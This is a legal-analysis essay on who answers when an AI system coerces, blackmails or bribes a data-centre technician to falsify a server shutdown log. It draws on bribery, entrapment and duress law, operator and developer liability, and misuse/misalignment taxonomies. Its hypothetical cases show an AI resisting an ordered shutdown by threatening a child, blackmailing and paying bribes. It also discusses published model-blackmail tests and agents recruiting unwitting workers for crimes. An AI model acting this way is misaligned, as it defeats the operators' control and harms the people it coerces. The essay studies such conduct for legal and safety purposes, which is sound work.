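The main US federal bribery offence is in 18 U.S.C. §201. Subsection (b)(1) applies to "whoever" corruptly gives something of value to a public official, and in federal statutes "whoever" covers people and organisations such as companies. Subsection (b)(2) applies to an official who "corruptly demands, seeks, receives, accepts, or agrees to receive or accept anything of value" in return for being influenced or for violating an official duty. It does not specify who must provide the thing of value.

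An official who took an AI system's money to falsify a record could therefore be guilty of taking a bribe even if nobody was guilty of paying one. The Abscam investigation of the late 1970s gives some support to this reading. FBI agents offered bribes on behalf of a wealthy Arab sheikh who did not exist, and courts convicted a senator and six members of the House of Representatives. The cases show that the supposed payer need not be real, but they do not settle the question, because real agents were behind the invented sheikh.

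The technician in case C works for a private company, so §201 would apply only if they were carrying out official federal duties, perhaps by running servers for a government agency.

The UK's Bribery Act 2010 has no such limit. It covers activities in the course of a person's employment if others expect that person to act in good faith or impartially, or if the person is in a position of trust. Under section 2, a recipient is guilty if they request, agree to receive or accept an advantage, intending that someone will perform such an activity improperly as a result. The technician in case C does this.

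Section 2 also covers a reward for something R has already done. A technician who falsified the log for nothing and then accepted $20,000 as thanks would be guilty too. The section applies whether R takes the money directly or through a third party.

Section 1 of the Act requires the payer, whom it calls P, to be a person. Section 2 does not mention P or require that anyone has committed the section 1 offence. As section 2 is worded, the technician is guilty whoever or whatever made the payment, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

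New York's law is less helpful to the prosecution. Under section 180.05 of its Penal Law, an employee commits commercial bribe receiving by taking a benefit "from another person", without the employer's consent, on an understanding that it will influence the employee's conduct. New York defines a person as a human being or, where appropriate, an organisation such as a company. If no human was behind the offer, the technician can credibly argue that they took nothing from "another person".

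The prosecution could charge an attempt instead. In New York, impossibility is no defence to an attempt if the crime would have been possible had the facts been as the defendant believed. A technician who thought a human competitor was sending the messages could therefore be guilty of attempted bribe receiving, while, strangely, one who correctly guessed that the AI system was acting alone might not be. Either could still face a charge over the false entry.

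New Jersey avoids the problem by making it a crime for an employee to accept "any benefit" for knowingly violating a duty of fidelity. The state grades the offence by the size of the benefit, so an employee who accepted $20,000 could face up to five years in prison, compared with 18 months for falsifying the record.

In case C, the technician cannot successfully argue that the company itself was paying for the work, even though the AI system belongs to the company and pays from its account. The company had ordered the shutdown, and there would have been no need to deceive it about work it had asked for. The argument would be reasonable if the message had looked like an ordinary instruction with a bonus attached.

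### Entrapment

Entrapment is the only defence based on inducement. It applies when state agents tempt someone into committing a crime and the state then prosecutes that person for it.

The US Supreme Court first recognised the entrapment defence in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), a Prohibition-era case. An undercover agent visited Sorrells, talked with him about their service in the First World War, and asked him several times for whiskey before he produced some. The Court held that Sorrells could argue entrapment. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for drug addiction. The informer said he was suffering and begged repeatedly for drugs until Sherman bought some for him. The Court found entrapment and reversed the conviction.

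Federal courts ask whether the government induced the crime and, if so, whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agencies spent 26 months writing to a Nebraska farmer under the names of invented organisations before he ordered illegal child pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction 5–4 because the prosecution had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government approached him.

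The entrapment defence in section 2.13 of the Model Penal Code depends on the methods of the police instead of the character of the defendant. It applies when police use persuasion or inducement that creates a substantial risk of drawing in people who were not ready to commit the crime. The defendant must prove this to a judge. The defence is unavailable when the charge involves causing or threatening injury to anyone other than the person responsible for the entrapment, so it would not help a technician who took money to release the gas.

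In England, entrapment is not a defence, but a judge can stop a trial because of it. *R v Looseley* (2001) established that police may offer someone an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime but may not lure them into it. In a second case decided at the same time, undercover officers had offered a man cheap smuggled cigarettes and kept asking him for heroin. He eventually supplied some, apparently to keep the profitable cigarette trade going. The House of Lords held that the trial judge had been entitled to stop the case.

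None of this helps the technician if the AI system acted alone. The Code requires an inducement by a law enforcement official or a person cooperating with one, and US federal courts do not recognise entrapment by private parties. English courts are almost as strict. They upheld the conviction of John Alford, an actor who supplied drugs to a newspaper reporter posing as a rich sheikh. In a 2018 case about a group that posed as a child online to catch sex offenders, the Court of Appeal accepted that very serious misconduct by private parties might justify stopping a trial, but it allowed that prosecution to continue.

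If the police had set up the AI system to see who would take a bribe, the technician could argue entrapment. The federal defence would probably fail in case C, because the technician accepted a single offer at once, which suggests that little persuasion was needed. It would be much stronger if the system had spent two years trying to persuade the technician, as the agencies did with the defendant in *Jacobson*. The technician would have a better argument under the Code, because $20,000 for a minute's typing might well tempt people who would not otherwise take bribes. An English judge would also ask whether the police had good reason to suspect anyone at the data centre.

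Courts should apply the rule even if prosecutors argue that the officers only told the system to look for dishonest staff and did not tell it to offer a bribe. The officers chose the tool, and the state is relying on the evidence it produced. If courts accepted the argument, the police could avoid the rule by giving their software vague instructions.

In *Sherman*, Justice Frankfurter based the entrapment defence on the principle that courts should not take part in prosecutions that the state has manufactured. This explains the defence better than the weakness of the person who gave in, which would be a reason to cover private tempters too. A court that convicts someone who took a rogue AI system's money is not helping the state to do anything improper. The same message can therefore give a defence to a technician who received it from the state but not to one who received it from a rogue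 AI system, which may seem unfair because both were equally tempted.

Another reason for the line is that the law can usually punish a private tempter, but this reason does not apply when the tempter is an AI system. Acquitting the technician would make matters worse, however, because the one person who knowingly chose to deceive the company would also go unpunished.

A better argument for changing the rule is that many people who would never look for a bribe might eventually take one from an AI system. The system could study thousands of employees' debts, choose a sum for each person, and keep up a friendly correspondence for months at little cost. This is a good reason for lighter sentences in some cases, and for companies to control which systems can make payments. It is a weaker reason for an acquittal, since the technician could have refused without losing anything they already had.

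The line would be hardest to draw if the police discovered a rogue AI system offering bribes and left it running for a fortnight to see who accepted. They would not have made the offers, but they would have deliberately let them continue and used the results. I expect an English judge would look closely at such a case. The outcome under the Code would depend on whether the police had cooperated with anyone.

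### Workers who do not know what a job is for

The technician in case C knows that the log is false, but workers who take jobs through a site such as RentAHuman may know much less. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls these workers "taskers" and argues that an AI agent could divide a crime among them. One might buy fertiliser and another a backpack, while others rent a storage unit, find out where a big sporting event will take place and buy tickets for it. Each errand is legal, and no worker would know that it was part of a terrorist attack.

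Under existing law such a worker is an innocent agent, a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime and who is not guilty of it. Krook gives the old English example of Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. Only Saunders was guilty of murder.

A worker can lose this protection without knowing the whole plan. According to Krook, a person is guilty of helping with a crime only if they know the "essential matters" that make it one. In *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), a man had guided a car to a pub, knowing that the men in the car planned a terrorist attack but not what kind. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because a bombing was among the crimes he thought they might commit. Krook adds that a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately asks no questions may also be guilty.

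The technician who took the photographs in case D did not knowingly help a thief if they thought the pictures were for a market survey, even if taking them broke a site rule.

Krook worries that when an AI agent plans the crime and the workers know nothing, there may be nobody to convict, and so no deterrent. The paper's introduction and conclusion propose strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind, for workers where the risks are common knowledge. The part about workers is more cautious. It sets out the existing knowledge test and suggests that courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care, for example by making checks before they accept a huge transfer of money.

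The case for strict liability is weak. If workers cannot find out what a job is for, the threat of punishment can only deter them from taking jobs at all. On RentAHuman, workers could not even tell which jobs came from an AI agent. Strict liability would also make it much easier for the police to go after workers. Krook notes that the police may be tempted to do this when the user is anonymous, because the workers are the only people they can identify.

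The phrase "common knowledge risks" may be meant to protect such workers. But if prosecutors had to show that any sensible person would have seen the danger, the test would be closer to carelessness than to strict liability. A duty of reasonable care would be fairer and would still cover someone who accepted $500 to receive one-time security codes for a stranger's bank account.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

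The closest human parallel is an arson attack in east London on 20 March 2024, in which people committed a serious crime for paymasters they had never met. According to the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, wanted to burn a warehouse that handled aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer, communicated with its representatives on Telegram, where they used the names Privet Bot and Lucky Strike.

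Earl offered the job to another online contact, Jake Reeves, who brought in his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah recruited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver. They stopped for petrol on the way. Rose lit the fire while Mensah filmed it and streamed it live to Earl. A lorry driver tried to put the fire out, and people had to leave nearby flats. Nobody was hurt, but the damage was about £1.3 million.

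The men were poorly paid. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence that Mensah received it. Reeves expected £8,000, but Earl told him he would get nothing because the fire had not met Wagner's standards. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency.

Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty to aggravated arson. A jury convicted Mensah, Rose and Asmena of the same offence and acquitted their driver, who said he did not know about the plan. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb passed sentence on 24 October 2025.

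| Offender | Part in the arson | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Arranged it for Wagner | 17 years in custody and 6 on licence, including time for other offences |
| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | 12 years in custody and 1 on licence, including 3 years for agreeing to take foreign intelligence money |
| Nii Mensah | Recruited two others and filmed the fire | 9 years in custody and 1 on licence |
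| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | 8 years in custody and 1 on licence, plus 10 months for carrying a knife |
| Ugnius Asmena | Found the driver and waited in the car | 7 years in custody and 1 on licence |

The prosecution accepted that only Earl knew at the time why Wagner wanted the warehouse burnt. Lawyers for the other four argued that the judge should not treat the arson as connected to terrorism in their clients' cases. She disagreed, comparing the four to a burglar who steals a locked case for a fee without knowing what is in it. If it holds medicine for a gravely ill person, the theft is more serious than if it holds someone's lunch, and the burglar takes that risk by agreeing to the job. She added that their ignorance still counted in their favour, and called the extra aggravation moderate for the three men who went to the warehouse.

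The same reasoning would apply to case C. A technician who takes $20,000 to keep a server running, without asking what it does, risks a heavier sentence if the server turns out to be destroying hospital records. They would be less culpable than someone who knew about the records, but could not expect the court to sentence them as though the server had been running billing jobs.

Need did not excuse the recruits either. Asmena was 19 and effectively homeless when he joined the plot. He received the shortest sentence of the three men who went to the warehouse, but he was also the youngest. Earl said that his Wagner contacts had groomed him, but the judge found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed". An AI system could make the same kind of approach, and recruits at the bottom of the chain would have no way to tell that it came from an AI.

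The driver was acquitted, although he had driven the others to the fire and away from it. If hired helpers were strictly liable, his ignorance would not have been a defence.

One of the offences did depend on who was paying. Reeves learned after the fire that Earl was working for Wagner, and went on discussing further attacks for money. Section 17(2) of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to agree to accept a benefit from a foreign intelligence service if the person knows, or ought to know, where it comes from. The judge accepted that Reeves might only have been trying to trick Earl into paying what he owed, but agreeing was enough to commit the offence. An AI system acting for nobody is not a foreign intelligence service, so a technician who took its money would not commit this offence.

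A sixth man, Ashton Evans, took no part in the fire, but Earl had told him about it beforehand and sent him part of the warehouse's postcode. Evans received six years in custody and one on licence for failing to tell the police what he knew about terrorism, and another three years for drug dealing. English law does not normally punish people for failing to report a crime, so a technician who turned down the $20,000 and told nobody would usually be safe from prosecution. But if the offer revealed a planned terrorist attack, they would have to report it.

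## Who answers for what a coerced helper did

When one person forces another to commit a crime, a court can acquit the person who was forced and convict the one who made the threat. But no court can convict an AI system. If the system in case A acted on its own, the technician may be acquitted, and then nobody would answer for the false entry unless the company that ran the system or the developer that built it can be held legally responsible.

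### How guilt passes to the person who made the threat

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causation. If a customer buys a kitchen knife and decides to stab someone with it, the customer caused the injury, not the shopkeeper. An act done under a serious threat is not free in this sense, so it does not break the chain between the person who made the threat and the harm.

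The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed the conviction because the man had made his own informed choice to inject. They also named duress as a situation in which the law does not assume that a choice is free. If Kennedy had forced the man to inject at gunpoint, the injection would not have broken the chain of causation between Kennedy's act and the death.

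*R v Bourne* (1952) shows that a coercer can be convicted even if the person he coerced would have escaped punishment. Bourne had twice forced his wife to commit a sexual offence with a dog. Prosecutors did not charge her, but a jury convicted him of aiding and abetting. He argued on appeal that he could not have aided a crime if she was not guilty of one. The Court of Criminal Appeal disagreed, because duress would have saved her from punishment but would not have meant that no crime had taken place.

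Courts can also treat the coercer as having committed the crime through the helper, as they do when someone uses an innocent agent. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), which Krook discusses, a husband led a drunken friend to believe that his wife consented to sex. The husband was guilty of her rape, but the friend was not. A coerced helper, unlike that friend, knows what is going on, so *Bourne* is the closer precedent for case A.

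The Model Penal Code uses one rule for both kinds of helper. Under section 2.06(2)(a), a person is accountable for someone else's conduct if they have the state of mind the offence requires and cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it. The section does not mention duress, but a helper with a complete defence can reasonably be called "innocent".

German law is more exact about when the coercer becomes the perpetrator. Section 25 of the Criminal Code punishes someone who commits an offence "through another" as its perpetrator. Under a principle developed by the scholar Claus Roxin, this applies to a coercer when the law excuses the coerced person. For most threats, the relevant excuse is section 35, which covers danger to life, limb or liberty. If the threat is milder, the coerced person answers for the act and the coercer is normally an instigator. German courts have made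 exceptions, most famously when they convicted East German defence officials as perpetrators of killings by border guards who were themselves guilty.

### Cases A, B and C

To apply these rules, imagine first that a human sent the technician each message.

In case A, the sender would be guilty of the false entry, and the technician would not be guilty if the plea of duress succeeded. Roxin's principle leads to the same result, because an attack on the daughter would endanger the life or limb of a relative.

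In case B, both the sender and the technician would be guilty. The sender would have committed blackmail and procured the false entry, and the technician would have no defence that shifts the blame to the sender. Hart and Honoré's theory fits this case less well, since someone who gives in to save a marriage does not act quite freely either. In law, a blackmailer can therefore have helped to cause an act while the blackmailed person remains fully responsible for it.

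In case C, the technician made a free and informed choice. The payer would be guilty of encouraging the crime, but that would not reduce the technician's guilt.

Responsibility therefore passes wholly to the coercer only in case A. When the sender is an AI system rather than a person, nobody is guilty in case A, and cases B and C each have one guilty person where there should be two.

The directed variant does not have this problem, because the engineer who told the AI system to threaten the technician's family can be convicted much as Bourne was. The people hired to injure the daughter would answer for any attack they made or attempted, but they would share the guilt for the log entry only if they knew the threat was meant to bring it about, and the AI system had no reason to tell them that.

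The technician's excuse rests on what people can fairly expect of a frightened parent. That does not change when the coercer cannot be held responsible, so the lack of anyone else to answer for the crime is not a reason to blame the technician.

### Krook's five scenarios, with a coerced helper added

Krook looks for criminal liability in five situations where an AI agent gets people to help with a crime:

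- **The misaligned agent.** A user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and it hires people to run an illegal pyramid scheme.
- **The criminal user.** Someone gets round an agent's safeguards and has it organise a bank robbery.
- **The unknown user.** The person behind the agent has hidden their identity, so nobody can tell what they asked for.
- **The group of users.** Several people instruct one agent, with no chain of command.
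- **Several agents.** Agents recruit other agents, which hire people who each see only a small part of the plan.

Krook assesses the liability of four parties (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker) in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. In only one is a party clearly liable, and that party is the criminal user. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or negligently ignored, and in the other nine the party is not liable.

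The count makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine belong to the AI agent, which Krook assumes can never be guilty, so they would remain even if every human involved were convicted. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Krook rates the developer's liability "unlikely" in two scenarios and "very unlikely" in a third, and the totals work only if the "unlikely" ratings count among the ten and the "very unlikely" one among the nine. More importantly, the hired worker's guilt depends on knowledge in all five scenarios, so in each there may still be someone to convict.

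Krook does not discuss duress, which can remove that last possibility. A hired worker escapes liability by not knowing about the crime, whereas the technician in case A knows that the entry is false and escapes liability because of duress. The table lists Krook's answers for the misaligned agent, followed by predictions for the false log entry in the technician's cases.

| Party | Krook's hired worker | Case A | Case C | Directed variant |
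|---|---|---|---|---|
| User or operator | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | The engineer is liable |
| AI system | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Developer | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Helper | Depends on knowledge | Excused, if duress succeeds | Liable | Excused, if duress succeeds |

In Krook's column, a court has nobody to convict if the hired worker did not know about the crime. In case A, the court may have nobody to convict even though the technician knew. That is tolerable for a false log entry, but it would be much harder to accept if someone had died.

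### An operator who ignored the danger

The operator, the person or company that runs the AI system, is the natural candidate to bear the remaining responsibility. In case A, the operator is the technician's employer, which gave the system access to email and a payment account and could have revoked access to either.

A company is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason, even if it doesn't want any crime to happen. Recklessness would not make the employer guilty of the false entry, because the offences that might apply in New Jersey and England require intention. Convicting the employer would also be odd because it was the one deceived.

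Suppose instead that the AI system threatens to harm the daughter unless the technician disables a fire alarm, and a colleague dies in a fire that night. In England, duress can be a defence to manslaughter, so the technician might be acquitted. The company could still be guilty under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 if a gross breach of its duty of care caused the death and the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of that breach. Under Hart and Honoré's theory, the company could not easily argue that the technician's act broke the chain of causation, because the act was not free.

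How much a company must have known is harder to say. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI in the United States, compares three cases:

- In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They said that executives had known about the design flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted the company.
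- In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.
- In California, two large dogs killed a neighbour of their owner, Marjorie Knoller. There had been about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs, and people had told Knoller to muzzle them. A jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter, and the state's supreme court later held that this kind of murder requires awareness of endangering someone's life.

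An employer that left an AI system's accounts open after the system had threatened two other technicians would look much like Knoller. An employer with no warning would be closer to the company in Tempe. Published tests in which models blackmailed fictional executives fall somewhere between, because they put every operator on notice of a general danger but don't show that a particular system, with its own training and instructions, is dangerous. Krook suggests drawing a similar line in a new law modelled on England's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous can be liable without being careless.

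Prosecutors would find it even harder to convict the operator of assisting a crime. According to Just Security, they would have to prove that the operator intended the crime to succeed, and knowing about the crime and being indifferent to it is generally not enough. Managers of the website Backpage were convicted after editing prostitution advertisements to get them past moderation. The case against FedEx, which had kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, collapsed four days into the trial.

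An operator may also have wanted a lesser wrong than the one the AI system committed. Suppose the engineer tells the system to bribe the technician, and it threatens the daughter instead. Krook writes that users are liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible outcome. English law once applied that rule to people who commit crimes together, but the UK Supreme Court rejected it in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence of intention. The engineer intended the false entry and would probably be guilty of that however the system obtained it, but convicting the engineer of the threat would require more than proof that the engineer foresaw it.

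Companies are also difficult to hold responsible, because many offences require a state of mind and UK law has traditionally looked for a company's state of mind in a few senior people. Krook points to an Australian alternative called systems intentionality, which infers a company's intentions from its policies and processes, including automated ones. Under that approach, a company that connected an AI system to its payments and ignored every alert could be reckless even if no manager knew all the facts.

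### The developer

Few prosecutors would charge the developer in case A, because the developer didn't know about the technician and didn't choose what the system could access. A civil claim is more realistic, but the victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable.

Krook regards foreseeability as the main obstacle, since an AI agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody predicted. That argument has become weaker for blackmail since developers began publishing tests in which their own models used it. A developer could foresee that an agent with an email account might threaten somebody without foreseeing the exact message to the technician. The argument is stronger for violence, because none of those tests involved a model threatening to have someone attacked.

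A developer may also argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation. This argument is fair when a user deliberately defeated the developer's safeguards, but weak when it relies on the technician's act, because the developer's own product coerced the technician.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to civil claims and leaves other defences available, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. If the company in case A were sued, it could not use the autonomy defence, but the claimant would still have to prove that the company had done something wrong.

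Elsewhere in the United States, the law is unsettled. Members of the Trump administration have argued that existing liability law will keep AI companies careful without new rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who pays for harm by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in that article, fears that an agent might do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law would hold nobody responsible.

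Several proposals would change this, though none of them is law:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, adds that a developer without reasonable safeguards would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. The bill might cover the ventilator case, if the AI system broke into the machine. It would not cover a threat sent by ordinary email.
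- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported. Stanciuc writes that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The SAFE AI Act would impose safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The technician's daughter is plainly a third party. The technician, who works for the company using the model, may not be.
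- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, would normally require someone who alleges a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The training methods that sharply reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests would be useful evidence, provided they existed when the developer released the model.
- The Future of Life Institute (2026), a charity that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a state bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The flooded town in the dam case would surely qualify, and a false log entry would not.

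The EU has already passed legislation that goes further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software need not prove carelessness. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which a threat against a child could easily cause.

The best argument for strict liability is that outsiders can rarely show what a developer did wrong in training a model, whereas the developer can spend money on making it safer. Krook replies that researchers have worked on these problems for more than twenty years without finding a way to prevent every jailbreak, so there may be limits to how much safer strict liability can make models.

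In case A, the developer did not connect the system to a payment account or leave one technician alone with the server. If only the developer had to pay, the employer would also have less reason to limit the system's access. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute deals with this better by allowing joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any of the responsible companies. The companies would then have to divide the loss among themselves, which is fairer than asking the victim to work out whether the model or its instructions were to blame.

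### The AI system itself

Some scholars would sanction the AI system itself. In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor discuss AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, but for which no human is to blame. They accept that such a system cannot deserve punishment, but propose sanctions outside criminal law for systems that weigh costs and benefits. If a trading agent treats a penalty as a cost, a large enough penalty should deter it from manipulating the market.

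Krook replies that AI systems have no bodies, feel no guilt and can copy themselves. The lack of guilt barely weakens the proposal, which relies on calculation. Copying is a more serious problem. If an authority disables one instance of a model, the user can open another, but restricting the whole model also shuts down the many instances that did nothing wrong.

The systems that make threats may not calculate in this way. If models in the blackmail tests were following a familiar kind of story, as Kutasov and colleagues suggest, a penalty might make little difference. Changing the training, which is usually the developer's job, reduced blackmail far more than forbidding it did.

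Another proposal, Krook's "Algorithmic Corporation", would tie a user's agents together in a single legal entity with its own money. A court could fine or bankrupt the entity. Victims could sue it, but its money would come from the people who funded it, so the result might be little different from making those people liable directly. Victims could even be worse off if the owners kept little money in the entity.

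Even if nobody can charge an AI system, a court may need to call its conduct unlawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a "Fictive Approach", which asks whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. It compares the AI to a king who is immune from prosecution but whose acts can still be lawful or unlawful. The article favours giving AI agents real legal duties, mainly because they may act so unlike humans that the comparison with a human fails. But that comparison is easy when the threat is to stop a man's ventilator, so the fictive approach would help the technician's defence by supporting the argument that the threat is "unlawful force" under the Model Penal Code.

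### Whether the helper must still pay

An acquittal does not settle who bears the loss. Suppose leaving the server on destroyed a small firm's records, and a criminal court acquitted the technician because of duress. Without a conviction, the court could not order the technician to pay compensation, but the firm could still bring a civil claim.

English civil courts have long been unsympathetic to defendants who acted under threats. In *Gilbert v Stone* (1647), a man who had entered someone else's land and taken a horse said that twelve armed men had threatened his life. The court rejected this defence. The owner had lost the horse either way and had done nothing to cause the danger.

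People who were right to cause damage may also have to pay for it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted sensibly, but it upheld an award of $500 to the dock's owner. Similarly, under section 904 of the German Civil Code, an owner must put up with damage to property if it is necessary to prevent much greater harm, but can then claim compensation.

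These rules make sense where the person who caused the damage gained by it. The shipowner saved a ship at the dock owner's expense. The technician likewise protected a daughter at the expense of a firm that had no say, and it is reasonable to feel that the technician owes the firm something. But a ruinous damages award would in effect punish the technician for an act that the criminal court had excused.

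The firm would do better to sue the company in any case. An employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and the firm may also have a contract with the company. If the company paid the firm and then tried to recover the money from the technician, the technician could object that the company's own AI system had made the threat. English courts can divide a loss between wrongdoers according to what is just and equitable, and on these facts the technician's share should be small or nothing. If the company had known that the system was dangerous, the technician might well have a claim against it for the distress.

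The technician has a weaker claim to avoid paying in cases B and C. In case B, the blackmailed technician could have reported the threat and had no excuse in criminal law, so a court would have more reason to order a contribution, though the company should still pay a large share. In case C, the technician should expect to lose the $20,000 before anyone decides who pays the rest.

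## Misuse, misalignment or neither

The company has to decide what to fix, regardless of who is guilty or who pays. If a person told the AI system to threaten the technician, the company should find that person and take away their access. If nobody did, it should keep the system disconnected until someone has changed it. Researchers use the words "misuse" and "misalignment" largely to separate these two problems. But most of their definitions cover only a user and an AI system, while these cases also involve a helper.

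### Three published definitions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It divides the risks into four areas. In misuse, a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI system causes harm without knowing that its output would do so. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

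In cases A to D, no user asked for a threat or an offer. The technician may use the maintenance system every night, but never instructed it to harm anyone. All four cases are therefore misalignment, provided the system "knowingly" caused the harm.

Shah and colleagues give that word a very wide meaning. It applies whenever the reason for the harmful output lies in the AI system or its training, even if the system could not state the reason. If blackmail merely follows a familiar kind of story, as Kutasov and colleagues suggested, it would still be misalignment, because the model learned those stories in training.

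The directed variant is misuse, because the engineer told the AI system to threaten the technician's family. Taken literally, Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment also covers it, since the system knowingly made a threat that its developer never wanted. They accept that their risk areas overlap, and they separate misuse from misalignment by asking which actor has bad intent. Here, that appears to be the engineer.

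The second definition comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents by cause. It records whether a human or an AI system caused each risk, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it came before or after deployment. An "other" category covers risks that arise from humans and AI systems interacting, and risks whose cause is unclear.

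Cases A, B and D are intentional acts by an AI system after deployment. Case C could be classified the same way or as "other", because it required both an offer and an acceptance. The directed variant is an intentional act by a human.

Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by type of harm. They list blackmail under malicious actors and misuse, and put AI systems that pursue their own goals under a separate heading. Someone who looked up case B under "blackmail" would therefore find it among the things criminals do with AI.

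A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. Two careful people could well disagree about case C. The team attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, but these are shares of the risks people have written about and do not show how often either kind happens.

The third definition is the broadest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society.

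Cases A to D are malfunctions under this scheme, and misalignment is one kind of malfunction. The experts call a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. Their example is an early chatbot that told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". They call it misaligned because nobody intended such output. This example is fairly close to case B, except that the chatbot made no demand.

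In the directed variant, whether the AI system was misaligned depends on whose intentions count. It did exactly what the engineer wanted, so it was aligned with its user but misaligned with its developer and with society.

None of these works discusses the technician. The table shows how their definitions would apply.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
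|---|---|---|---|
| A: threat of violence | Misalignment | AI system, intentional | Malfunction |
| B: blackmail | Misalignment | AI system, intentional | Malfunction |
| C: $20,000 | Misalignment | AI system or other, intentional | Malfunction |
| D: blackmail over an earlier paid job | Misalignment | AI system, intentional | Malfunction |
| Directed variant of A | Misuse, arguably also misalignment | Human, intentional | Misuse |

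### Why the paid helper is harder to place

Read literally, Google DeepMind's definition says that a misuser gives an AI system harmful instructions. Neither the coerced helper nor the paid helper fits it, because in both case A and case C the AI system gave the instructions and the technician carried them out.

Shah and colleagues group risks that similar safeguards can reduce. They separate misuse from misalignment because stopping bad human actors takes different measures from stopping bad AI actors. Applying that reason, rather than the definition itself, gives a less clear result and requires the company to ask who was working against it.

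In case A, an AI system threatened a technician, and only the system was misaligned. The technician would gladly have reported the threat if there had been a safe way to do it. The company should therefore set up a reporting channel that the AI system cannot read, and promise not to punish people who give in to threats.

In case C, the technician wants the deception to succeed, may delete the messages, and might accept another offer next month. Unlike a coerced helper, a willing paid one therefore looks like a second adversary. Because the technician does not want to raise an alarm, the company needs checks that work against dishonest staff, such as a second person who confirms each shutdown, or a power meter that shows whether the server is off.

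Even so, case C differs from ordinary misuse. Developers usually try to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, limiting access to vetted users, and watching for suspicious use. These measures would not have stopped the technician, who didn't ask the AI system for anything.

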